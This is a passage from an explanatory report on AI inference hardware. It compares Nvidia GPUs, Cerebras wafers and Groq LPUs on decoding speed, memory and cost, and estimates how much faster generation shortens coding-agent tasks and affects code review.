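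DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in version that guesses one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that the guess is right 80% to 90% of the time and makes generation 1.8 times as fast. Nvidia's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes how the company sped up a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. With eight B200s, eight-bit weights, merged kernels and a custom draft model, Nvidia reached more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user, four times its previous best on Blackwell. Artificial Analysis measured the result. The same kind of server produced 72,000 tokens per second in total when Nvidia set it up for throughput instead.

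The benefit shrinks as batches grow. Checking guesses is nearly free while the calculating units are idle, but in a large batch they have real work to do, and every wrong guess wastes some of it. Several groups have tested EAGLE-3, the type of draft model that Nvidia used:

| Test | Small batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on coding problems | 1.81 times as fast with 1 user | 1.04 times with 16 |
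| Qwen3-8B in a coding agent | Over 2.5 times with 1 user | Slower than ordinary decoding above 32 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B | 1.21 to 1.30 times with 4 users | 1.13 to 1.23 times with 64 |

The first row comes from *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), the second from *AgentSpec* (2026) and the third from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). The last two report conflicting results for large batches, although both used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. The third test used larger models and different tasks, either of which could explain the difference. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied several methods in vLLM and found that the large model's checking took up most of the time and that speeds were well below the theoretical maximum. For an operator with busy servers, a gain of 10% to 20% is probably a safer expectation than a doubling, unless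 the operator keeps batches small.

Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate machines, so that one user's long prompt doesn't delay the others. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) found that when the two shared a machine, a single new prompt of 1,024 tokens in a batch of 200 slowed decode by about 48%. When the same number of tokens continued an existing conversation, whose KV cache was already in memory, decode slowed by only about 2%. Most of a coding agent's requests continue an existing conversation, as the agent adds a file or a test result to what it has already read.

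*Prorsa* (2026) found larger effects in a system for training agents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 spread over 16 groups of GPUs, one prefill could stall decode in all the other groups, and such interference left GPUs idle 36% to 60% of the time. Separating prefill from decode removes those stalls and brings users closer to the speed limit, but it doesn't raise the limit, because each decode step still has to read the same weights and caches. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) cites vLLM's own documentation, which says that separation doesn't in itself increase throughput and that its main value is better control over waiting times.

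### Is external memory to blame?

Reuters wrote that inference chips spend relatively more time fetching data than calculating, and that Nvidia and AMD GPUs rely on external memory, "which adds processing time". This is basically right for decode. In the worked example, one GPU spends nearly all its time reading from HBM, so decode would speed up almost in proportion to memory speed.

The explanation is imprecise in places. Reuters wrote that inference "requires more memory than training", which confuses the amount of memory with the time spent reading it. Prefill is also part of inference, and arithmetic usually limits its speed. Reading from memory takes long because so many bytes have to pass through the connection, not because the data has to travel far, as the word "external" may suggest. Ma and Patterson list the delay for a read from HBM as 10 to 100 nanoseconds, which is negligible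 compared with 12.5 milliseconds.

The Reuters article attributed an advantage for Claude and Gemini to Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, but gave no measurements showing that TPUs gave Anthropic and Google faster answers. If they did, external memory can't be the reason, because TPUs also rely on HBM, according to Ma and Patterson.

Reuters also left out the communication between chips, which takes about 40% of the time per token in the eight-GPU example. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) includes network bandwidth and network delay as separate limits alongside arithmetic and memory. Reuters didn't mention batching either, although the same server in the table above gives a user anywhere from 53 to 383 tokens per second depending on it. In Nvidia's Llama 4 record, GPUs with external memory passed 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of a fairly large model,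 but with much lower throughput. OpenAI hasn't published the number of active parameters in the models behind Codex, so outsiders can't calculate how close its GPUs were to their limit when its staff complained.

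## How do chips from Cerebras and Groq generate text faster, and what do they give up?

Cerebras and Groq speed up decode by keeping the weights in SRAM instead of HBM. They also reduce the time that chips sharing a model spend waiting for one another. Cerebras does this by building a chip so large that most messages never leave it, while Groq connects hundreds of small chips and plans every message between them before the model starts running.

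### One chip per wafer

The WSE-3, the processor in Cerebras's CS-3 computer, is a grid of 84 identical blocks on one wafer. Cerebras runs wires across the gaps between the blocks instead of cutting them apart (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*). The blocks contain 970,000 tiny cores. Some are always defective, so Cerebras uses 900,000 and changes the wiring for each batch of wafers to go around the bad ones.

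SRAM takes up half of the silicon in Cerebras's chip and holds 44 gigabytes, or about 49 kilobytes per core. Each core reads its own share directly, and together the cores read 21,000 terabytes per second, about 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia B200 GPU.

The example model in the previous section had 100 billion active parameters of one byte each. If those were its only parameters, it would fit on three Cerebras wafers, which could read all its weights in about 5 microseconds, compared with 12.5 milliseconds for one B200. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the wafers could generate about 200,000 tokens per second, but no Cerebras system comes near that. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that a CS-3 system can give one user about 2,000 tokens per second on the largest models.

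So neither memory bandwidth nor arithmetic limits speed on a wafer, although the wafer can do less arithmetic than its size suggests. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption the figure is about 15,600 trillion, and the example's 200 billion operations would take 13 microseconds. Most of the remaining time probably comes from moving results between cores and from having to pass each token through the layers one after another. While one layer is working, cores that hold other layers, or experts the router didn't choose, can't help.

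Moving data off the wafer is the design's weak point. Each WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU can exchange with its neighbours. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the manufacturing method, which requires all 84 blocks on the wafer to be identical. Adding circuits for outside connections would mean adding them to every block, and most would end up in the middle of the wafer, where they can't reach the edge.

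Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, which gives each wafer a group of whole layers. The bandwidth between wafers is too low to split each layer across several of them, as GPU operators do across GPUs with tensor parallelism. After a token passes through the last layer on one wafer, that wafer sends the next one only the activation, the short list of numbers that the next layer works on. Cerebras ran Llama 3 70B this way on four wafers.

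Pipelining doesn't speed up a single user's answer on GPUs, but this limitation matters much less when each wafer reads its share of the model in microseconds. Sending data from one CS-3 wafer to another takes about 5 microseconds, roughly as long as one exchange among eight H200 GPUs. But for a model with 100 layers, the GPUs need 200 exchanges per token, while three wafers need three transfers, including the one back to the first wafer for the next token.

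### Many small chips on a timetable

The Groq 3 LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. Nvidia puts 256 of these chips in its Groq 3 LPX rack. Together they hold 128 gigabytes and have a bandwidth of nearly 40,000 terabytes per second, almost twice the bandwidth of a WSE-3.

A GPU controls many details while a program runs, such as which data stays in its caches and which message gets a busy connection. This makes the chip flexible, but the time a given step takes may vary. Groq left out the hardware that does this. According to XPU.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?*, Groq's LPU has no caches and no branch unit to choose between paths through a program. Instead, the compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, schedules in advance what every part will do in every clock cycle. This works because running a neural network is mostly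 a fixed sequence of calculations.

In a 2024 description of the LPU, Groq compares the chip to an assembly line. Data moves sideways across it through units that each do one kind of job, such as multiplying matrices or rearranging numbers, and pass the result to the next unit.

The timetable also covers the connections between chips. Each LPU has its own clock, and clocks drift apart, so the hardware continually corrects them to keep hundreds of chips in step. A chip can then send data in the scheduled cycle, and the receiving chip can use it as soon as it arrives, without either checking whether the other is ready. Such checks took up more than half of each exchange in the H200 tests.

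The timetable shortens the fixed delay before each transfer, which matters more than bandwidth for the small messages in decode. It also overlaps part of the transfer with the calculation, because an LPU can send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still calculating the rest (Peddie, 2026, *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*). Because these exchanges add so little delay, an operator can split each layer across far more chips before communication time cancels the speed gained.

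Artificial Analysis has tested the design on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. Nvidia, which ran the LPX system in its own data centre, reports a median output speed of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000-token prompts and 3,382 with 10,000-token prompts. Making the prompt ten times longer had no visible effect on speed, which is unusual and would help a coding agent late in a long task.

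Gemma fits in one rack of 256 chips with room left over, though, and the rack served few people. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in a talk that a rack decodes 11,000 tokens per second on this model. At the measured speed, that would be enough for about three users. A single B200 produces nearly as many tokens per second in total on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, when each user gets only 50. The two tests probably used texts of different lengths, so the comparison is rough, but that can't explain the difference between 256 chips and one.

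Fixed schedules also suit predictable work better than work that changes as the model runs. For example, the compiler can't know in advance which experts a mixture-of-experts model will choose. Nvidia told the same audience that it has to fit changing workloads like this into fixed schedules.

### How many chips a large model needs

CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) compares the LPU with Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. The table also includes the WSE-3, and the last two rows are derived from the first two.

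| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 288 GB | 0.5 GB | 44 GB |
| Bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 13 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds | 2.1 microseconds |
| Chips needed for a trillion parameters at one byte each | 4 | 2,000 | 23 |

One LPU has only about seven times the bandwidth of one Rubin GPU. Its much bigger advantage comes from having so little memory per chip. An operator needs 576 LPUs to store what one Rubin GPU can hold, and together they read data almost 4,000 times as fast as the GPU.

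The 2,000 LPUs would fill nearly eight LPX racks, and the 23 wafers would need eight racks of Cerebras's newer CS-4 design, which holds three per rack. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs, has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and could store the same model 20 times. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight would halve the number of chips and racks needed, but the current LPU doesn't support Nvidia's four-bit format. Nvidia plans to add it in the next version, the LP35.

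Groq's founders didn't plan for models of this size. When Groq disclosed its architecture in 2020, a typical language model was Google's BERT, with 110 million parameters. All of it fit comfortably on eight Groq chips, according to XPU.pub.

The calculation so far covers only the weights, but the KV caches need room too. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 60 equal layers of 16.7 gigabytes each. A wafer can hold two whole layers, so the operator needs 30 wafers rather than 23, which leaves about 320 gigabytes free in total. If the model's cache is as large as Qwen-2.5 72B's, one user with 100,000 tokens of text takes up 33 gigabytes, so nine such users fit. With DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache, about 45 fit. Eight LPX racks would have only 24 gigabytes left, enough for three users with the compressed cache and none with the larger one.

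Nine users would also leave at least 21 of the 30 wafers idle at any moment. Each token is on only one wafer at a time, so keeping all 30 busy takes at least 30 requests in progress. Xie and colleagues find this ironic, since the wafer was meant to run very fast with few users.

Batching can't make up for this the way it does on a GPU. On a B200, about 280 users can share each read of the weights before calculation takes longer than reading. On an LPU, the limit is about four users. On a WSE-3, calculation takes longer than reading even with one user.

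A hundred thousand tokens is a realistic length for coding. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and found that the median length was about 96,000 tokens. Nearly half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. Cerebras can move idle caches to a companion server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, but the wafer's connection is narrow, so the transfer takes several milliseconds each way.

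This makes long contexts expensive. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, with a context of a million tokens takes at least about 20 wafers. Those wafers hold 880 gigabytes, so they must have assumed roughly four bits per parameter. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 wafers, costing over $20 million and drawing a megawatt of power. In their May article, Xie and colleagues calculated that the price of 24 CS-3 systems would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which have about 100 terabytes of HBM between them, compared with about one terabyte of SRAM on the 24 wafers.

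The silicon is a small part of that price. A finished wafer costs Cerebras around $20,000, but the same article puts the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server at $450,000. Each wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, and Cerebras had to design its own power supply and cooling.

Cerebras can't expect the usual progress in chipmaking to fix its memory shortage, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Its second wafer had 40 gigabytes of SRAM and its third has 44. The CS-4, announced in August 2026, runs the same wafer design at twice the clock speed. This doubles the bandwidth to 43,000 terabytes per second and nearly doubles the power use, but doesn't add capacity. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, which is denser than SRAM, directly on the chip in its CS-6, and *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) reports similar plans for a later LPU.

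### GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers

An operator with enough money can run a large model by using many wafers. In May 2026, Cerebras served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, partly to counter what VentureBeat called a perception that its chips could handle only small and mid-sized models. In August it began running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's large models, for Ultrafast, a faster version of OpenAI's service.

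According to Cerebras (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has the same architecture, weights, precision, context configuration and reasoning settings on its chips as on OpenAI's standard service, so the speed doesn't come from rounding the weights further or substituting a smaller model trained to imitate the original. Cerebras splits the model into groups of layers and loads each group into the SRAM of a different CS-3, where the weights stay. For every token, an activation passes from wafer to wafer until the last one produces the output, and this cycle repeats up to 750 times per second.

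Cerebras doesn't say how many wafers GPT-5.6 Sol runs on, but *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) counts it among "multi-trillion-parameter models". If that means two trillion parameters, and each takes one byte, the weights alone would fill 46 wafers. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds. Trips between wafers, at 5 microseconds each, would account for about 0.23 milliseconds of that. Splitting a model over dozens of wafers therefore slows it somewhat, but most of the time would still go to work on the wafers. Direct links between CS-4 wafers can cut a trip to 2 microseconds, which would reduce the total travel time to about 0.09 milliseconds.

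Cerebras says the model is unchanged, and although it sells the hardware, the claim is plausible. Pipelining changes where the layers run but not the calculation, and OpenAI's customers can send the same questions to both services and compare the answers. The context length is less clear. A week before Cerebras published its description, Xie, Shan and Chu expected OpenAI to limit the model to 256,000 tokens on wafers, rather than the full million, to save memory. Cerebras's phrase "the same context configuration" suggests that OpenAI didn't, but Cerebras gives no figure.

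Cerebras and the SemiAnalysis writers also disagree about cost. Cerebras says that wafer-scale SRAM "already scales economically" to the largest models. In May, Xie and colleagues judged that large models were hard to serve economically on wafers, though they thought compressed caches like DeepSeek's might change that. Cerebras's plans give their view some support, because the company promises that the DRAM in the CS-6 will let the same models run on a system about a tenth of the size.

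### Sharing the work with GPUs

A cheaper remedy is to leave the part of the work that needs the most memory on GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, GPUs or similar chips handle prefill, then send the finished KV cache to SRAM chips, which do all of the decode. Cerebras has announced such systems with Amazon, which would use its Trainium chips for prefill (Amazon, 2026), and with AMD, which would use its Helios racks of GPUs (AMD, 2026). Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic capacity, which these chips have and a wafer lacks. But the SRAM still has to hold all the weights and every active user's cache during decode.

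Nvidia's main plan for its LPUs also divides decode. Each layer of a language model has two parts. The GPUs keep attention, which compares the new token with all the text before it and so needs the KV cache. The LPUs run the feed-forward network (the experts, in a mixture-of-experts model), which multiplies the result by weights that are the same for every user and needs no record of the earlier text.

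For one request, the process runs as follows:

1. Rubin GPUs read the whole prompt and store its KV cache in their HBM.
2. To write a token, the GPUs begin with attention in the model's first layer, for which they read the user's cache.
3. They send the result, a short list of numbers, over Ethernet to the LPX rack. A programmable chip at the entrance (an FPGA) passes it to the LPUs in time with their schedule.
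4. The LPUs that hold the chosen experts multiply the numbers by their weights and return the result to the GPUs.
5. The GPUs start attention in the next layer, and the exchange repeats until the last layer, when the model has its new token. The next token then starts again at step 2.

A model with 40 layers therefore needs 40 round trips per token (The Cryptonomist, 2026). To reach 1,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding, each layer has 25 microseconds for attention, the experts and the round trip. Nvidia says data crosses only once per full-attention layer, so a model that uses a less demanding form of attention in some layers would make fewer trips.

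While the LPUs process requests from one group of users, the GPUs can compute attention for another, and then they swap groups. Patel and colleagues call this ping-pong pipelining. It keeps both sets of machines busy, but each token still has to go through the same steps.

Dividing decode this way solves the cache problem because the caches stay in the GPUs' large memory. But it hardly reduces the number of LPUs needed. In DeepSeek R1, the feed-forward networks contain 669 billion of the 685 billion parameters. At that proportion, a trillion-parameter model would still need about 1,950 LPUs at one byte per parameter, and the buyer would also have to pay for the GPUs.

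Speculative decoding needs far fewer LPUs because they run only the draft model, while the GPUs run the large one. The two racks exchange only draft tokens, and each keeps its own KV cache. Patel and colleagues estimate that a draft model takes up tens of gigabytes, which would fit in one LPX rack. The gain is smaller, though, because the large model still runs at GPU speed. They estimate that a step usually yields 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens.

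According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's own performance curves show that as LPUs take over more of the work, each user gets output faster, but the system produces less total output for the same power. GPUs alone are still most efficient when users can wait.

A buyer of mixed systems also has to guess how many of each chip it will need. Xie, Shan and Chu note that the buyer fixes the balance between prefill and decode hardware when ordering machines that may run for five years or more. Demand has already shifted within such a period, as reasoning models increased the amount of decode and coding agents later reduced the amount of prefill by reusing cached text. An operator with only GPUs can move them between the two jobs, but an LPU bought for decode is of little use for prefill.

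## How much does faster generation help with coding?

A 15-fold rise in output speed would make many coding tasks only two or three times as fast, because an agent also spends time running tools and waiting for each response to begin. That is still a much bigger gain than in casual chat, where reading a response usually takes longer than generating it.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, or about five tokens per second. At that rate, a 750-word answer takes over three minutes to read. A model running at 50 tokens per second writes it in 20 seconds, so a faster chip would mostly put the text further ahead of the reader. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, Xiao and Yang (2025) propose slowing a chatbot down on difficult passages and giving the spare capacity to other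 users. This saved up to 16.8% of the computing in their tests. They assume that readers lose nothing as long as the text keeps up with them. They don't apply this to code generation, where the user may wait for the whole output before reading it, or to communication between agents.

Chat users may not want the fastest response. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first token. The delay hardly changed how people used the chatbot, and those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers less thoughtful and useful than those who waited longer. Many took a pause as a sign of deliberation, though the longest waits frustrated some. The experiment varied only the wait for the first token, and people paid to finish a task may tolerate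 delays that a customer wouldn't. The results still fit Altman's remark that speed matters less to casual ChatGPT users than to programmers.

A coding agent usually can't make its next model call until the last tool has returned its result, so a delay in any call holds up everything after it. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The agents averaged 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses per request. Much of the output is also text that nobody reads. Hidden reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output tokens, and most of the rest was code, tool instructions and short progress notes.

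### The parts of a task

When OpenAI launched Codex-Spark, its fast coding model, in February 2026, it compared the model with a larger one on two coding benchmarks. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take by adding four parts:

task time = (output tokens ÷ output speed) + (prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed) + tool time + network overhead

A faster decode chip shortens only the time spent generating output tokens. As an invented example, suppose a task needs 20,000 output tokens, 120 seconds of tool use, and a total of 30 seconds for prefill and network delays.

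| Output speed | Generating tokens | Everything else | Whole task | Compared with 50 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 400 s | 150 s | 550 s | – |
| 100 tokens/s | 200 s | 150 s | 350 s | 1.6 times as fast |
| 200 tokens/s | 100 s | 150 s | 250 s | 2.2 times |
| 750 tokens/s | 27 s | 150 s | 177 s | 3.1 times |
| 2,000 tokens/s | 10 s | 150 s | 160 s | 3.4 times |

Going from 50 to 750 tokens per second makes generation 15 times as fast, but the whole task only about three times as fast. Even an infinitely fast chip would leave the 150 seconds that aren't spent generating tokens. Most of the benefit comes early. The first doubling, to 100 tokens per second, saves 200 seconds, whereas going from 750 to 2,000 saves only 17.

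The benefit depends heavily on the share of time spent on tools, which varies a lot from task to task. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this share on three sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench Verified (bugs and other issues from real projects), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Marathon (tasks that can take hours). *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) gives an average for three coding benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the effect of a 15-fold increase in output speed if the agent spent all its non-tool time generating tokens. The real gains would be smaller because some of that time goes to prefill and network delays.

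| Work measured | Time spent on tools | Largest gain from 15 times the output speed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon, median task (Yu and colleagues) | 12% | 5.6 times as fast |
| SWE-bench Verified (Yu and colleagues) | 35% | 2.5 times |
| Three coding benchmarks (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 39% | 2.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Yu and colleagues) | 40% | 2.3 times |
| Developers' own sessions (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6 times |
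| SWE-Marathon, task with the most tool time (Yu and colleagues) | 74% | 1.3 times |

Yu and colleagues write that decoding is often no longer the slow part of an agent's work, since specialised hardware now generates thousands of tokens per second. In their own measurements, which used a 27-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia GPU, tools took less than half of the time on average in all three sets. This is compatible with their claim, because tools take a larger share of the time when the model is faster.

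The 60% figure for developers' own sessions may not apply to ordinary programming, because Zhu and colleagues logged their own work, which is research on computer systems and probably involves more long experiments. The total also depends heavily on a few slow calls. Those lasting over a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the tool time. In the median request, tools took only 0.3 seconds and the model took 29 seconds. So faster generation would shorten most requests considerably, even though it would save a smaller share of the total hours.

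The tool time in the logs also includes time when the tool wasn't running. For Codex, nearly a fifth of the time between a tool call and its result fell outside the execution time that the software reported. Zhu and colleagues suspect that part of this was spent waiting for someone to approve the command.

Agents can also spend less time waiting for tools. The system built by Yu and colleagues predicts the agent's next tool call and runs it early on a private copy of the files. It discards the result if the agent makes a different call or if the relevant files have changed. This made SWE-bench tasks run 1.31 times as fast without changing the main model's output speed, though it needed a second GPU to help with the predictions.

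### How far to blame the chips

In April 2026, OpenAI engineers Yu and Nathan gave a fuller account of Codex's delays than the company had in February. In *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, they write that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 ran at roughly 65 tokens per second and that inference on GPUs used to be the slowest part of the agent's loop. This is the best evidence on record to support the unnamed source's statement to Reuters that OpenAI staff blamed GPU-based hardware for some of Codex's weakness. Zhu and colleagues found a similar speed in logs, measuring a median of 61 tokens per second for Codex during decode. The speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000, so developers got the slowest output late in long sessions.

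The engineers also describe delays that no chip would have fixed. A single bug fix could take dozens of requests, and OpenAI's software checked and processed the whole conversation again for each one, even if the agent had added only one test result. Around November 2025, OpenAI began reducing these delays by keeping more data in memory, cutting out calls to intermediate services and speeding up some safety checks. Together, these changes shortened the time to first token by close to 45%, but that still wasn't enough for a model as fast as Codex-Spark.

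OpenAI then built the persistent connection that it announced in February, when it also reported halving the time to first token. While the connection is open, the server keeps the earlier conversation in memory and runs some checks only on new content. Yu and Nathan say the work made agent loops 40% faster end to end. They don't say how that gain differed between slow and fast models, which matters because slow generation had partly hidden the overhead.

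The illustrative task probably understates these delays. Codex wrote an average of 415 tokens per model call in the logs, so a task with 20,000 output tokens would need about 48 calls. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex took 3.1 seconds per call to produce its first token. Over 48 calls, that adds up to about 149 seconds, rather than the 30 assumed earlier. The next table uses the 149-second figure and keeps the 120 seconds of tool time.

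| | 3.1 seconds to each first token | Half that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 669 s | 594 s |
| 750 tokens/s | 295 s | 221 s |

Here the faster chip saves 374 seconds, and halving the first-token delay saves about 74. If the task resembled this one, slow generation was the larger problem, and the Codex staff had a good case. But with this longer delay, the chip alone makes the task only 2.3 times as fast, and making it three times as fast requires both changes. Halving the delay cuts the task's time by a ninth with the original chip and by a quarter with the faster one.

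The split between chips and software is only approximate. The 3.1 seconds include prefill, which also runs on AI chips, and perhaps time in a queue, which more chips of any kind could shorten. The logs also run from September 2025 to June 2026, so they include sessions from before and after OpenAI's changes.

The logs give some support to the idea that Codex was slower than its main rival, Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues found a median speed of 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex, counting from the last input to the end of the model's output. Some of the difference arises because Claude's calls tended to produce more tokens, so the initial delay lowered their average speed less. The logs don't record which chips either company used, so they can't confirm Reuters' suggestion that Google's hardware gave Claude an advantage.

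### What a wait costs the developer

A one-minute delay can take up more than a minute of a developer's time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily, a third of them software engineers. The participants found it hard to plan around a wait because they couldn't tell how long it would last. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, but they tended to feel they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned turning to their phones or social media. Those who left often stayed away longer than they had meant to, then had to work out where they had left off.

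The researchers then observed 16 people building small web tools or making videos with agents. The median wait was 76 seconds, and participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs. When the researchers added a side panel where people could ask about the agent's work and plan the next step, that share fell to 13%. The waits were about as long as before, so a better interface can apparently keep people on the task without a faster chip. But participants also reported a higher mental workload.

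Pu and colleagues cite an old rule of thumb in interface design that people keep their train of thought through a delay of about one second and lose attention after about ten. A faster chip that cut the 76-second wait to a third would still leave a wait of 25 seconds, long enough for developers to lose attention. A small edit with 1,000 output tokens, no tools and three seconds before the first token takes 23 seconds at 50 tokens per second, but a little over four at 750. That is under the ten-second mark, so the developer can see the result and correct it straight away.

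OpenAI seems to have designed Codex-Spark for this kind of work. By default, the model makes small, targeted edits and doesn't run tests unless asked, so the developer has to decide when to test. This avoids much of the time spent running tools, which a faster chip can't shorten.

In its January announcement of the Cerebras deal, OpenAI wrote that people use AI more, and for more valuable work, when it answers without a noticeable wait, but it published no figures to support this. The claim is plausible, but it describes a benefit to OpenAI's business, and people can use a tool more without finishing more software. None of these studies ran the better test of giving developers the same coding model at two speeds and comparing what they complete.

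### Unattended work and code review

Speed matters less when the developer isn't waiting for the result. When it announced Codex-Spark, OpenAI said that its largest models could work on their own for "hours, days or weeks". A developer who starts a five-hour job in the evening and checks it the next morning gains nothing if it finishes in one hour. Developers can also run several agents at once and review whichever has finished. They then need more total output rather than faster output from each agent.

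Faster generation can still save the most time on long jobs. Tools accounted for only 12% of the time in the median SWE-Marathon task, so the model's speed largely determined how long the task took. Cutting a day's run to a few hours would be worth a lot to a team that can't continue without the result, but less if no one needs the answer sooner.

In ordinary sessions, the agent spends most of its time waiting for the developer. Zhu and colleagues found that the gaps before a person's next message took up 92% of session time. Many of those gaps were nights or meetings, but even with each gap capped at an hour, waiting for the developer took 64% of the time and generation took 14.5%. If generation were instant and developers read and typed at the same pace, such a session would be about 15% shorter.

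After the agent finishes, someone may still have to check its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Total pull request volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing code rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

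The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. After the first human review, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to be approved and merged than other changes of similar size by the same author. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

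Those developers used Cursor and Claude Code, presumably at ordinary speeds for most of the period, and still doubled their output. Faster generation would have sent even more code to the same reviewers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a wider study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 MIT Sloan report on the study. The 180% includes agents that work on their own in the background, but the release figure excludes them because they can't release software directly. Without these agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with releases. App stores received more new apps, but total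 downloads didn't rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps in between, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If human work became 10% more expensive relative to AI, developers would increase their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. When one input is such a poor substitute for the other, making it much cheaper or faster adds little without more of the other. The study compares developers with and without AI tools, rather than fast tools with slow ones, so it is only indirect evidence about output speed. But it suggests that faster generation would help most at the stage where AI has already helped most.

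AI can also do some of the reviewing, and faster chips would speed that up. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. The interviews suggest that reviewers often turn to AI because they already have too much to read.

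## Can Nvidia's chips be the best value and still too slow?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia delivers the best performance per dollar for inference, while seven unnamed people said that its hardware was too slow for some of OpenAI's work. Both can be right, because a GPU server's speed and cost per token depend on how many people it serves at once. Serving more people lowers the cost per token but slows each person's response. Nvidia's machines are very good value at the speeds most customers get, but the cost per token climbs steeply at higher speeds. On large models, they haven't come close to the speeds that Cerebras offers.

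### How cost rises with speed

Engineers plot this choice as a curve, with output speed per user on the horizontal axis and throughput per chip on the vertical axis. Each point is one way of running the machine. The curve slopes downwards because operators speed up answers mainly by shrinking the batch, so fewer users share each read of the model's weights. In an example from *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a tenfold increase in speed per user, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts a GPU's total output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

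Dividing throughput by a chip's hourly cost or its power rating gives throughput per dollar or per megawatt. For a single machine, this changes only the scale of the curve. The choice of measure matters more when comparing machines, because one chip can have higher throughput per megawatt than another but lower throughput per chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) says that OpenAI designs for throughput per megawatt because it is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space.

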